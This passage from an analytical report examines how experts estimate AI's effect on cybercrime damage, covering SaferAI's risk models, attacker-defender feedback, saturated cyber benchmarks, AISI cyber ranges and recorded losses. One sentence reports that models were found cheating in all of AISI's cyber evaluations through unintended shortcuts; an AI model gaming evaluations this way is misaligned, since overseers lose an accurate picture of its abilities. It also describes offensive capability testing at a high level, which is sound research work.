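The calculation also assumes that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently, but they may use similar AI models and find many of the same ones. Halstead and Righetti argue that this overlap helps defenders, who then fix flaws that attackers would have used. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that attackers may exploit those flaws before the fixes reach users. Overlap hurts defenders until users install the fixes and helps them afterwards, so its net effect depends largely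 on how long that takes.

In data from 2008–14 cited by Halstead and Righetti, about half of users had installed a patch after around 100 days. In 2021, organisations patched 80% of vulnerable Microsoft Exchange servers within ten days and over 92% within 23. Attackers were already exploiting those flaws, so this was probably faster than usual. For widely used software today, Halstead and Righetti guess that 90% of patches are in place within two weeks to three months.

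Attackers can now move much faster than that. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, and the model produced demonstration exploits for 18 of them, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Attackers can tell from a patch where the flaw was, so if defenders use AI to find and patch hundreds of flaws at once, they may put users who are slow to install the patches at greater risk for a while.

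Halstead and Righetti expect better AI models to raise the risk of worms in the first weeks or months after the models' release, but find the longer-term effect unclear. They think defenders would start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as companies replace old software with software they checked with AI before release. The National Academies' 2026 expert consultation, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, also predicts that attackers will gain in the near term, and says that investment and collaboration could later shift the advantage to defenders.

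Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is more optimistic. It reported that Mythos had found 271 flaws in Firefox, and it argues that flaws are finite, so defenders can eventually remove them all. Rescorla accepts that this may happen in the end but expects attackers to outpace defenders in the short term. Mozilla had early access to Mythos, which most software makers don't get. Rescorla also considers having AI rewrite old programs in safer programming languages, which used to cost too much, but warns that engineers can't easily review so much new code.

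These are all forecasts. The measurements cover how fast users install patches and how fast an AI model can write exploits, but not whether victims lose more money as a result. If the forecasts are right, an estimate for a whole year will average a dangerous start with a safer end, so a developer could learn more by asking about the first three months separately.

### Correlated factors and copulas

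When Roger raised these reactions, Kryś agreed that they matter and said that SaferAI's models are limited because they treat all the risk factors as independent. But dependence between uncertain factors is a different problem from feedback between attackers and defenders.

Suppose the number of attempts is either 10 or 100 and the damage per success is either 1 or 10, with equal chances, and that every attempt succeeds. If the two are independent, the expected damage is 55 × 5.5 = 302.5. If they are always high together or low together, the expected damage is the average of 10 × 1 and 100 × 10, or 505. In that case, multiplying the averages underestimates the damage because it gives too little weight to the case where both are high. If high attempts always went with low damage, and low attempts with high damage, the expected damage would be only 100.

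Copulas can represent such dependence. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one with a chosen dependence between them. The most familiar kind, the Gaussian copula, works as follows:

1. Draw two numbers from bell curves that have the chosen correlation.
2. Convert each number into a percentile.
3. Look up the number of attempts at the first percentile and the damage at the second.

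Each factor keeps its own distribution, and only the way the factors combine changes. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between the bell curves makes attempts and damage match two thirds of the time, and the expected damage is 370.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper to SaferAI's cyber study, lists copulas among the tools for estimating AI risk. SaferAI hasn't used them because someone has to estimate the correlations. Jackson and colleagues point out that ten factors have 45 pairs. SaferAI's experts already gave 50 estimates each, so estimating a correlation for every pair would almost double their work. If the correlations changed with the level of AI, there would be 225 to estimate. Kryś doubted that copulas would be worth the extra work if the experts estimated the correlations badly.

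Jackson and colleagues nevertheless say that assuming independence is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

Roger thought that independence matters mainly once a model already includes every crucial consideration, and the example supports this. If AI doubles the number of attempts in every case, expected damage rises from 302.5 to 605 with independent factors and from 505 to 1,010 with fully dependent ones. The independence assumption changes the dollar totals, but the uplift is a factor of two either way. Feedback between attackers and defenders can change the uplift, as it did in the first table.

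A copula also can't show the effect of an intervention. It may show that years with high ransoms tend to have many attacks, but not whether banning ransom payments would reduce attacks. Predicting that requires a model of how attackers make decisions.

### Putting the reactions into a model

Standard Bayesian networks can't represent feedback directly because their arrows can't form a loop. They can't include a cycle in which successful attacks attract more attackers, more attackers cause greater losses, the losses lead to better defences, and better defences make attacks less likely to succeed. Modellers can get around this by copying each factor for each period, so that success in January affects attempts in February. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible but warn that it adds many quantities to estimate. Their alternatives are to keep the models fixed and replace them often, or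 to simulate individual attackers and defenders who follow rules. They also report concern among workshop participants that the field has too few resources to keep up.

A much cruder model needs only two additional numbers. Let k be the factor by which AI would multiply the success rate if defences stayed the same. Suppose attempts rise with the success rate to the power a, and defenders reduce the success rate by the damage to the power d, with everything measured relative to the baseline. Once both sides have finished reacting, the damage has risen by a factor of

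L = k^((1 + a) / (1 + d(1 + a)))

The table shows this factor for an AI model that doubles the success rate (k = 2).

| | Defenders don't react (d = 0) | Fourfold damage makes them halve success (d = 0.5) | Doubled damage makes them halve success (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attempts stay the same** (a = 0) | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| **Attempts rise in proportion to success** (a = 1) | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| **Attempts rise with the square of success** (a = 2) | 8 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

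The total depends heavily on how attackers react if defenders don't react, but hardly at all if defenders react strongly. SaferAI's assumption of fixed defences is therefore the more serious simplification, at least over several years. In the first months, before defenders have caught up, the left-hand column is a better guide.

The table leaves out what defenders spend. If damage rises by a factor of only 1.4 because every firm has doubled its security budget, the outcome is worse than it looks, and a developer deciding whether to release a model should count that spending too.

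More elaborate models do include it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a game in which the defender invests first and the attacker then decides how much effort to make. In one comparison, letting the defender pay for faster repair as well as better detection of flaws cut the expected time that a system stayed compromised from 0.79 to 0.30, in the model's units. It also cut the defender's total cost, including the investment, from 6.57 to 4.10. Part of the benefit arose because the attacker had less reason to invest when the defender could repair the damage quickly. When attacks were expensive enough, the attacker gave up even without extra defence.

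*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches a less comforting result. In its model, AI helps attackers partly by making defences less effective, so it is worth more to attackers when there are more defences to weaken. For example, if AI cancels a quarter of the defence, a defence that would have stopped 20 of 100 attacks stops 15, and one that would have stopped 80 stops 60. The attacker gains 5 more successes in the first case and 20 more in the second. The defender is still better off with the stronger defence, but it gives the attacker more reason to invest in AI.

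The two papers reach different conclusions on whether better defence discourages or encourages attackers. Both results are theoretical and don't come from data on real criminals. They help show which reactions matter, but SaferAI couldn't take a value for a or d from either paper.

### Attacks that no scenario describes

Neither copulas nor feedback can solve the problem of attacks that don't exist yet. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. They assume that no such hackers attempt this today, so the baseline numbers of actors and attempts are zero, and multiplying them by any uplift still gives zero. Experts would have to estimate the number of future attackers from scratch.

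Someone has already thought of that attack. Murray and colleagues say that modelling the risk of a completely new kind of attack would need a different approach from theirs.

One partial solution is to add a direct estimate to the step-by-step total. The organisers could ask experts for the chance that attacks outside all the scenarios will cause at least $10 billion in damage in a year. An expert who answered 3% and expected a typical loss of $30 billion would add $900 million to the expected annual damage, almost nine times SaferAI's baseline for small-business ransomware. The estimate would be very rough and, judging by the experiment with the car that wouldn't start, probably too low. But a rough guess is easier to defend than leaving the estimate out, which amounts to assuming zero.

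### Whether experts asked for a total include the reactions

Kryś said the biggest drawback of risk models for now is probably that they are static, and conceded that a single figure for attacks per actor doesn't capture what happens after the first attack. But Kryś wasn't confident that a direct estimate would do better, because it relies more on the experts' own picture of the world. An expert asked for a total would have to predict, in their head, how gangs, victims and governments will respond to one another, and the formula above shows how much the answer can change with the assumptions.

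The written reasons in GovAI's worm study suggest that some participants considered how attackers and defenders react to each other. Answering the direct questions, several wrote that AI helps both sides but that there may be a "dangerous window of vulnerability" when a new capability appears. Some of those who doubted the value of a four-month head start also wrote that defenders might not know which flaws to fix first.

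Respondents who mention a reaction may still give it the wrong weight, however. GovAI's step-by-step formula assumes that AI brings no benefit to defence, so if respondents thought the benefit would be large, one might expect their direct totals to be lower than the formula's results. The totals were higher, but other differences between the two methods could explain this, such as the later worms that only the direct question covered. Respondents also expected less risk if defenders got early access, but that policy also delayed attackers' access. Neither result therefore shows whether respondents gave defenders' reactions the right weight.

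None of the surveys discussed so far tested directly whether experts' totals include feedback. Organisers could do so fairly easily by asking half of a panel for the total assuming that defences and the number of attackers stay as they are, and asking the other half without that restriction. If the two groups gave similar answers, the second group would probably be ignoring the reactions or expecting them to cancel out, and their written reasons could help to show which. SaferAI could also ask its own experts how many more attempts they would expect if the success rate doubled, and how far defenders would reduce that rate if losses doubled. Those two answers would give rough values for a and d, with much less work than estimating 45 correlations.

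## What benchmark scores tell experts and what fuller information adds

Experts can only base their estimates on what they know about the AI model, however the question is worded. SaferAI told its experts only the model's level on Cybench or BountyBench, while Roger would tell them everything known about the model. Events since late 2025 mostly support Roger's doubts about benchmark scores, though some of the other evidence is also hard to interpret.

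Cybench's 40 exercises come from four hacking competitions and cover areas such as cryptography, web security and forensics. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check. SaferAI ranks the tasks by the fastest human times, which run from a few minutes to over 24 hours.

BountyBench's 40 software flaws come from "bug bounty" programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The AI model has to find, exploit or repair a flaw. Murray and colleagues found that the size of the reward did not reliably indicate difficulty, so they used a language model for most of the ranking.

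They chose these two benchmarks partly because no AI model was yet close to a perfect score on either. That was true in October 2025, when they ran their final calculations.

### One task in place of a whole model

SaferAI describes a whole model by the hardest task it can solve. This works only if models solve tasks roughly in order of difficulty.

On Cybench, models' results used to follow task difficulty closely. In a British and American government test from December 2024, which Murray cites, five models each solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks that had taken the fastest human team up to 32 minutes, and did so on every attempt. They solved only a few of the harder tasks. Results on BountyBench followed difficulty much less closely. SaferAI's conversion credited the best late-2025 model with solving 14 tasks, but the model had failed 12 of them.

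Newer tests also show models solving tasks out of order. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the following success rates on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard ones than on the easy ones. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but AISI has also noticed in its own tests that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

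Even the human times are a rough measure of difficulty. A task may take a long time because it is tedious, and the fastest team may have happened to know the trick.

If models don't follow the ranking, two models at the same level can have different strengths. Suppose one model solves half of a benchmark's tasks, mostly in cryptography, and another solves a different half, mostly in breaking into web applications. The second would be much more useful to the ransomware gangs in SaferAI's scenario, which get in through web applications, but an expert who knew only the scores would have to give both models the same estimate.

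### The 2025 pilot

SaferAI first asked experts to turn Cybench results into probabilities in a pilot study published in March 2025. The study covered a single attack step in which, after tricking someone at a large American company with a phishing email, a criminal group has to create malicious software and get it running there. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

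Murray asked experts how likely the group would be to succeed with an AI model that could solve a given Cybench task but nothing harder. The experts answered this for five tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, they had 15 minutes to read a description, make an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups and revise it.

Nine experts took part in the two-hour online workshop. Two had to leave after the first hour, and Murray excluded two others who had misunderstood the question, so only five people's answers remain for the harder tasks.

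The experts estimated that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest tasks, they estimated 40% to 65%. Much of that range comes from the two groups disagreeing. On the fourth task, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three remaining members of Group A settled on 55%, 60% and 60%, while both remaining members of Group B settled on 33%. In a step-by-step model, Group A's average would multiply the total damage by 2.3 and Group B's by 1.3.

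Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve such difficult problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that competition exercises are isolated puzzles, whereas creating malware for a real attack means handling many connected problems at once. Group B also pointed out that few people know how to get the most out of an AI model.

Both groups had the same information about what the model could do but disagreed about how relevant solving puzzles is to crime, so a more precise Cybench score wouldn't have settled this argument. Murray concluded that researchers should develop tests closer to real attacks and that building more capture-the-flag tasks wouldn't help.

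The pilot also suggests that agreement within a panel can be misleading. Group A's first estimates for the fourth task ranged from 40% to 60%, but after the discussion the members of each group were within five percentage points of one another. If SaferAI had convened only one group, it would have reported a fairly firm estimate of either 58% or 33%.

Some experts also paid more attention to what a task involved than to its rank. Two of the three in Group A gave a lower estimate for the third task than for the second, although the third had taken the fastest human team three times as long. One of them explained that the third task was more tedious and required less creativity. That is a sensible view of the task, but their estimates are inconsistent if a model that can solve the third task can also solve the second.

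### How much the estimates depend on the scores

In SaferAI's later study of small-business ransomware, the human experts' estimates rose more steeply from the easiest task to the hardest on BountyBench than on Cybench. Murray and colleagues suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant to the factors they matched it with, or that the five tasks they chose from it may cover a wider range of difficulty.

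The factors themselves could also explain part of the difference. SaferAI used BountyBench for the number of gangs and the number of attempts, which have no upper limit, and Cybench for steps such as lateral movement, where the probability can't exceed 100%. But Cybench also covered the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery, which also have no upper limit, so this can't be the whole explanation. Asking experts about the same factor with each benchmark would help separate the benchmark's effect from the factor's.

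Even then, a steep rise would show only that experts consider a benchmark informative. In the pilot, Group A's estimates rose much more steeply than Group B's with the same benchmark, and nobody knows which group was right.

The experts also disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues think this partly reflects real uncertainty about how AI that can solve harder tasks would affect attacks. SaferAI's estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable models, which are the ones developers now have to decide about.

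For some factors, the benchmarks provide almost no information. Neither tests social engineering (manipulating people rather than computers), yet SaferAI's largest uplift from late-2025 AI was for the invoice scam. The simulated experts can't have learned from hacking exercises how well AI models write personalised emails, so they must have relied on what they already knew. If a new model were much better at deceiving people but no better at hacking, its scores would give SaferAI no reason to raise the estimate.

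This is a serious gap, because the experts in the LEAP survey expected deception to be a main driver of future losses. AISI has developed a method that could partly fill it by measuring how much text-based AI models help with three fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

### Models with the same perfect score

GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. SaferAI set its late-2025 level at 55%, the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic gave it, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic had left out the other five tasks for technical reasons. It concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the most capable models. So about six months after SaferAI's final calculations, Cybench, one of its two benchmarks, no longer met SaferAI's requirement that a benchmark be unsaturated.

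Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had also scored 100%. An expert who knew only the Cybench results would have had no reason to think that Mythos Preview was more dangerous. But the two models differed greatly when they had to turn known flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

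The count of 181 doesn't mean that Mythos Preview found 181 ways to break into Firefox. In a formal version of the test with 250 trials, nearly every successful run used the same two flaws. Across that test and a variant with those two flaws removed, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could use four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one. The test also left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which is meant to contain a successful attack. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that Mythos Preview was far more reliable than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits, but weaker evidence about how many Firefox users an attacker could have harmed with it.

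Saturated benchmarks also confused the public debate about Mythos Preview. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it on several benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed that model's release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that many of those benchmarks were close to saturation and that some of the comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on this index (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

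The sceptics had a better case on finding flaws than on exploiting them. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, after some of them had begun using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on the search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that several AI tools had reportedly checked before.

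Real-world evidence of this kind is closer than a Cybench score to what a developer wants to know, but it is harder to attribute to the AI model. If spending on the search triples and the number of flaws found also triples, the model may be no better than the one before it.

### Whole attacks in a simulated network

AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, and they also showed differences between models with the same Cybench score. In April 2026, AISI reported results for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, which also had a perfect Cybench score, averaged 16.

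Small differences in reliability matter much more in a long attack than in a single exercise. A model with the same success rate at each of 32 steps would need a rate of 96.3% to finish three attacks in ten. At 99%, it would finish more than seven in ten. SaferAI's scale couldn't show this difference, because it counts a task as solved once a model succeeds more than nine times in ten.

Ranges can also include features that capture-the-flag exercises lack. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* criticises such exercises as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that attackers must evade. AISI's ranges use realistic network layouts, a mix of operating systems and some defensive software.

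But ranges can become saturated too. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the hardened network from the opening section, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in every completed run. AISI had underestimated the pace of progress, as had GovAI's respondents, who expected AI to reach their exploit threshold only around 2030.

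The two Astra models have identical success rates but differ in speed and cost. Help Net Security reports that the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes the newer model almost three times as fast and about 60% cheaper. An expert could use these figures to estimate how many attacks a gang would attempt in a year, which is hard to do from a success rate alone.

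An expert can learn more from Zero Energy about some of SaferAI's attack steps than about others. Because of a configuration error, the models began with access to internal systems, though without login credentials. Mathur reports that AISI said a real attacker would still have to get into the network and avoid or outpace its security team. The result is good evidence about what a model can do inside a network, such as gaining administrator rights, but not about initial access. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

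The simulated network was also unusual because it was small, had no real users and managed logins without the cloud services that most organisations now use. Real networks may be easier to attack because they contain old, forgotten systems, or harder because someone is watching them. An expert still has to decide how far to adjust the result, as the pilot's experts had to decide how far to trust a Cybench score. The adjustment is probably smaller for a cyber range than for Cybench, because a range already combines the steps of an attack.

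According to Engadget, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed Zero Energy's security design, responded to the result by advising organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. That would include SaferAI's nine risk models, which date from December 2025.

### Transcripts, trials and misuse

A transcript is the full record of what a model did during a test, including its failed attempts. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the logs contained many attempts to get past one of Firefox's defences, all of which failed because of a design change Mozilla had made earlier. A list of the flaws Mythos Preview found wouldn't have shown this. Knowing which defence held helps an expert judge an attack step because it suggests which targets would be safer.

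Transcripts can also show that a score is misleading. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model that gets the answer through an unintended shortcut can earn the same score as one that does the work, without showing the skill the test was meant to measure.

Nobody can read all the records of these runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The organisers would have to summarise the records for a panel, perhaps with another AI model, and their choice of what to include could influence the estimates.

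A trial with human users would answer SaferAI's narrow questions most directly. Researchers would compare the success rates of hackers given an AI model and hackers working without one, which would measure uplift instead of inferring it from what the model does alone. Murray and colleagues consider such trials the ideal, but say they are costly and sometimes impossible. For example, no one can run a realistic trial of a state's best hackers attacking a defence contractor.

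The disagreement in the pilot gives an idea of how large a trial would need to be. Suppose the true success rate is 25% without AI and 58% with it, as Group A expected for the fourth task. A trial would need about 31 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate with AI is only 33%, as Group B expected, it would need about 500 in each arm. A small trial could therefore provide good evidence for Group A's estimate if it is right, but could hardly distinguish Group B's estimate from no uplift.

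Observed misuse shows what criminals try outside the artificial setting of a test, including kinds of fraud that no benchmark covers. But before a release, it can come only from earlier models or a small group of early users, and developers may miss some of it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to vetted partners, so a lack of reported crime among them would be weak evidence about what would happen if anyone could use it.

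| Evidence | What it helps most to estimate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Technical skill at isolated tasks | Saturates, and experts disagree about its relevance |
| Cyber range | Success at several connected attack steps | No active defenders so far, and no choice of victim |
| Transcripts | Why attacks fail, and whether a score is genuine | Too long for experts to read |
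| Trial with human users | Uplift at a particular attack step | Expensive, and impossible for some attackers |
| Observed misuse | What attackers choose to do with AI | Mostly arrives after release, and much goes undetected |

All these test results also depend on how much computing the tester pays for. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changes both a model's measured capability and how fast the most capable models appear to be improving. Experts should therefore know a test's computing budget, because a state may spend far more on an attack than a tester spends on a run.

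### Models that do not exist yet

The best argument for benchmarks is that experts can use them to judge models nobody has built, whereas transcripts and trials with human users require an existing model. SaferAI's experts estimated the risk from a model that could solve every task, although the best model at the time could solve only one in eight on BountyBench.

Benchmarks are also repeatable, so the experts have to answer only once. When a new model comes out, SaferAI can look up its level and read off the estimate. If experts instead had to study a detailed description of each model, every release would require a new panel, and SaferAI's panel took eight weeks for one scenario. AI is improving fast enough to make this a problem. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes how AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete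 by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or roughly tripling each year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which would mean nearly a sixfold increase each year.

Saturation removes much of this advantage. SaferAI can still look up a new model's Cybench level, but Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and any better model will all be at the top level, so the experts' answer for that level has to cover models with very different capabilities.

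SaferAI's plan to add further risk indicators, such as cyber ranges and transcript analysis, quickly becomes impractical if the experts have to consider every combination of levels. With ten factors and five levels per indicator, the number of estimates from each expert is

10 × 5ᵏ

where k is the number of indicators per factor. One indicator requires 50 estimates, two require 250, and three require 1,250.

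Murray and colleagues suggest two ways around this. One is to ask only about combinations that are likely to occur. For example, if a model's levels on two benchmarks are never more than one apart, 13 of the 25 combinations remain, and an expert makes 130 estimates instead of 250. That is still a lot of work, and it leaves out models with uneven abilities, for which a second indicator is most useful.

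The other option is to combine the indicators into an underlying ability, such as skill at writing exploits, and ask experts about five levels of that ability. The number of estimates would then stay at 50 however many tests were included. Epoch AI's index already combines benchmarks in a similar way. But an expert can't picture what a gang could do with a model from its index score alone. The organisers would have to describe what models at each level can typically do, which would bring SaferAI's question closer to the one Roger proposed.

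An expert giving a direct estimate can consider all the evidence at once, without giving a separate answer for every combination. The expert still has to decide how much weight each piece deserves, and the pilot showed how differently experts can interpret even a single score. Nobody has yet tested whether also giving experts ranges and transcripts would make their estimates more accurate.

Organisers can give experts fuller information and still ask about future models by describing an outcome that no model has achieved. GovAI did this when it asked about AI that lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits. While Zero Energy was still unsolved, a panel could have estimated the expected damage from a model that could break into it every time. A panel could now do the same for a model that solves Irregular's elite challenges, which both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra failed.

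## How either kind of estimate could be checked against recorded losses

The obvious way to find out which method works better is to compare each method's estimates with the losses that follow. SaferAI had not tested its nine models against incidents when it published them. Murray and colleagues say the results need further validation and that no verifiable data connect benchmark scores with uplift. The direct estimates in LEAP, the MIT study and GovAI's worm study concern 2026 or later, so it is too early to score most of them.

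Even with perfect records, researchers could check only estimates of total damage, while a developer mainly wants to know the uplift. Suppose a panel predicts losses of $30 billion if a developer releases a model and $27 billion if it doesn't. The developer releases it, and losses come to $30 billion. The first prediction was right, but nobody can observe what the losses would have been without the release, so the $3 billion uplift remains untested. LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress have the same problem, because at most one of those scenarios will happen.

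### What the published totals measure

Published estimates of the global cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, written for GovAI, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) compared 27 estimates, 20 of which they derived from other people's data. The highest come from three models that RAND published in 2018, with total costs of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The last figure would be about 22% of the world's output. The first two models leave out how likely attacks are, so they estimate potential rather than actual damage. One of them counts every asset as exposed, and RAND acknowledged that this would include a cornfield.

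Lukosiute and colleagues put the cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

| Part of the total | Yearly cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money that individuals lose | $200 billion | A 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults |
| Losses and clean-up costs of organisations | $200 billion | A 2025 British government survey of 2,180 businesses |
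| Spending on prevention | $100 billion | Market research on security spending |

In the British survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack within the past year. About 16% of those had suffered harm, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That works out to about $730 per business across all businesses. Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied this by 3 to allow for other incidents at the same firm, by 1.4 million British businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from Britain to the world. The result is about $180 billion, which they round up.

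The multiplier of 3 is a guess. Counting only each firm's worst incident would give $60 billion. The average affected firm reported roughly 20 attacks a year, and if they all cost as much as the worst one, the total would be $1.2 trillion.

The GovAI report's estimate of losses to individuals seems to contain an error. The American survey covered six kinds of crime, which made up 30% of cybercrime against individuals in 2019 and 14% in 2024. The report lists 14% among its inputs but divides by 30%. Using 14% would raise the estimate from about $200 billion to about $440 billion.

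This is still the best available estimate of the total, because random surveys reach victims who never report a crime and readers can check every assumption. But it is itself a step-by-step model with several subjective factors, so testing SaferAI's method against it would partly mean comparing one such model with another. It also leaves out the value of stolen intellectual property, which is presumably most of the harm in SaferAI's espionage scenario.

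An increase of 20% would add $100 billion a year, which some developers' safety frameworks have treated as catastrophic. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the totals are too uncertain to reveal even an increase that large. They suggest watching for other signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software or changes in how many people scam operations employ. A standing panel of experts would then judge whether AI had raised the damage from a given kind of crime by, say, 20%. This would be useful for monitoring, but it couldn't show whether experts estimate damage well, because the panel's judgment would itself be an expert estimate.

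### The FBI's series

Loss figures compiled the same way every year can show how losses change, even if they are far too low. The FBI's figures are the most useful here. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $16.6 billion in 2024 and nearly $21 billion in 2025.

According to the head of the FBI's complaint centre, only 10–12% of American victims reported to it in 2016. If that share rose from 10% to 12% and the average loss stayed the same, reported losses would rise by 20% without any additional crime. Complaints rose by 17% between 2024 and 2025, but the figures can't show how much of the rise came from more crime and how much from more reporting.

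The series is also a poor measure of losses from hacking. Fraud accounted for over $17.7 billion of the 2025 total, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, attributes $8.6 billion to investment fraud but only $435 million to data breaches at businesses. For ransomware, the FBI leaves out the cost of recovery, which makes up about four fifths of the damage in SaferAI's small-business scenario. The series is therefore a poor test of SaferAI's models. It is still a fair test of LEAP's forecasts, which were about this same figure.

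To add anything, LEAP's experts will also have to predict losses more accurately than a simple trend line does. Someone who knew only the losses for 2022 and 2024, and assumed that the same growth rate would continue, would have predicted $21.1 billion for 2025. That is within about 1% of the actual figure, though such a close match is partly luck.

AI's share of the losses is harder to find than the total. According to SecureWorld, the FBI counted 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with an average loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. The FBI's report for that year was its first with a section on AI, so there is no earlier year to compare with. A victim may notice a cloned voice on the phone but is unlikely to know whether AI helped write the software that stole a password.

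Even a correct figure for the share of successful attacks that involve AI wouldn't measure the uplift, because some of those attacks would have succeeded without it. Suppose AI plays a part in 600 of 1,000 successful attacks, and 500 of those 600 would have succeeded anyway. The share is 60%, but AI has raised the number of successes by only 11%, from 900 to 1,000.

Loss records also can't show whether a step-by-step model reached the right total from correct inputs. Failed attacks mostly go unrecorded, so a hundred successes might come from 1,000 attempts with a 10% success rate or from 2,000 attempts with a 5% rate. Both cases produce the same losses, but a developer choosing between safeguards would want to know which is true.

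### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Attacks that use AI seem to have increased sharply in autumn 2026. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open AI models or illegally resold access to other models. They were exploiting weaknesses that defenders already knew about. On December 5, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October, but it didn't identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

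In an earlier assessment, the NCSC judged it almost certain that most threat groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source AI models. This direct expert judgement has proved correct, but it covered what attackers would do, not how much damage they would cause. The phrase "a marked rise" is also too vague to compare with an estimate in dollars.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate in October was about 7.5 times the average for the previous six months. The Japanese report *Double Trouble* links many of the breaches to AI tools, but this is an opinion rather than a measurement. It also notes that one attack on a cloud provider can lead to many reports, because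 each affected company may have to file its own.

A second Japanese count shows a much smaller increase. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* reports that the market research firm MM Research Institute recorded 454 leaks from cyberattacks between January and September and 31 more by October 13. The daily rate in October was only about 1.4 times the rate in the earlier months. A forecast of a doubling would have been much too low by the regulator's count and too high by the firm's.

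Neither count measures how much money victims lost. If attacks rise fivefold while the average loss falls from $100,000 to $20,000, total losses stay the same. This could happen if AI makes it worthwhile to attack smaller victims. In MM Research Institute's data, leaks at firms with up to 300 employees nearly doubled, while those at firms with over 1,000 rose by a third.

Official counts can also move in unexpected directions. The NCSC classed 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026 (ITPro, *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*), down from 204 the year before (Security On Screen, *NCSC*). This 60% drop doesn't show that serious attacks fell by as much, because the count depends on what victims report and how the agency classifies it. The latest year also ended just before the autumn rise began.

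### A forecast that came due in July

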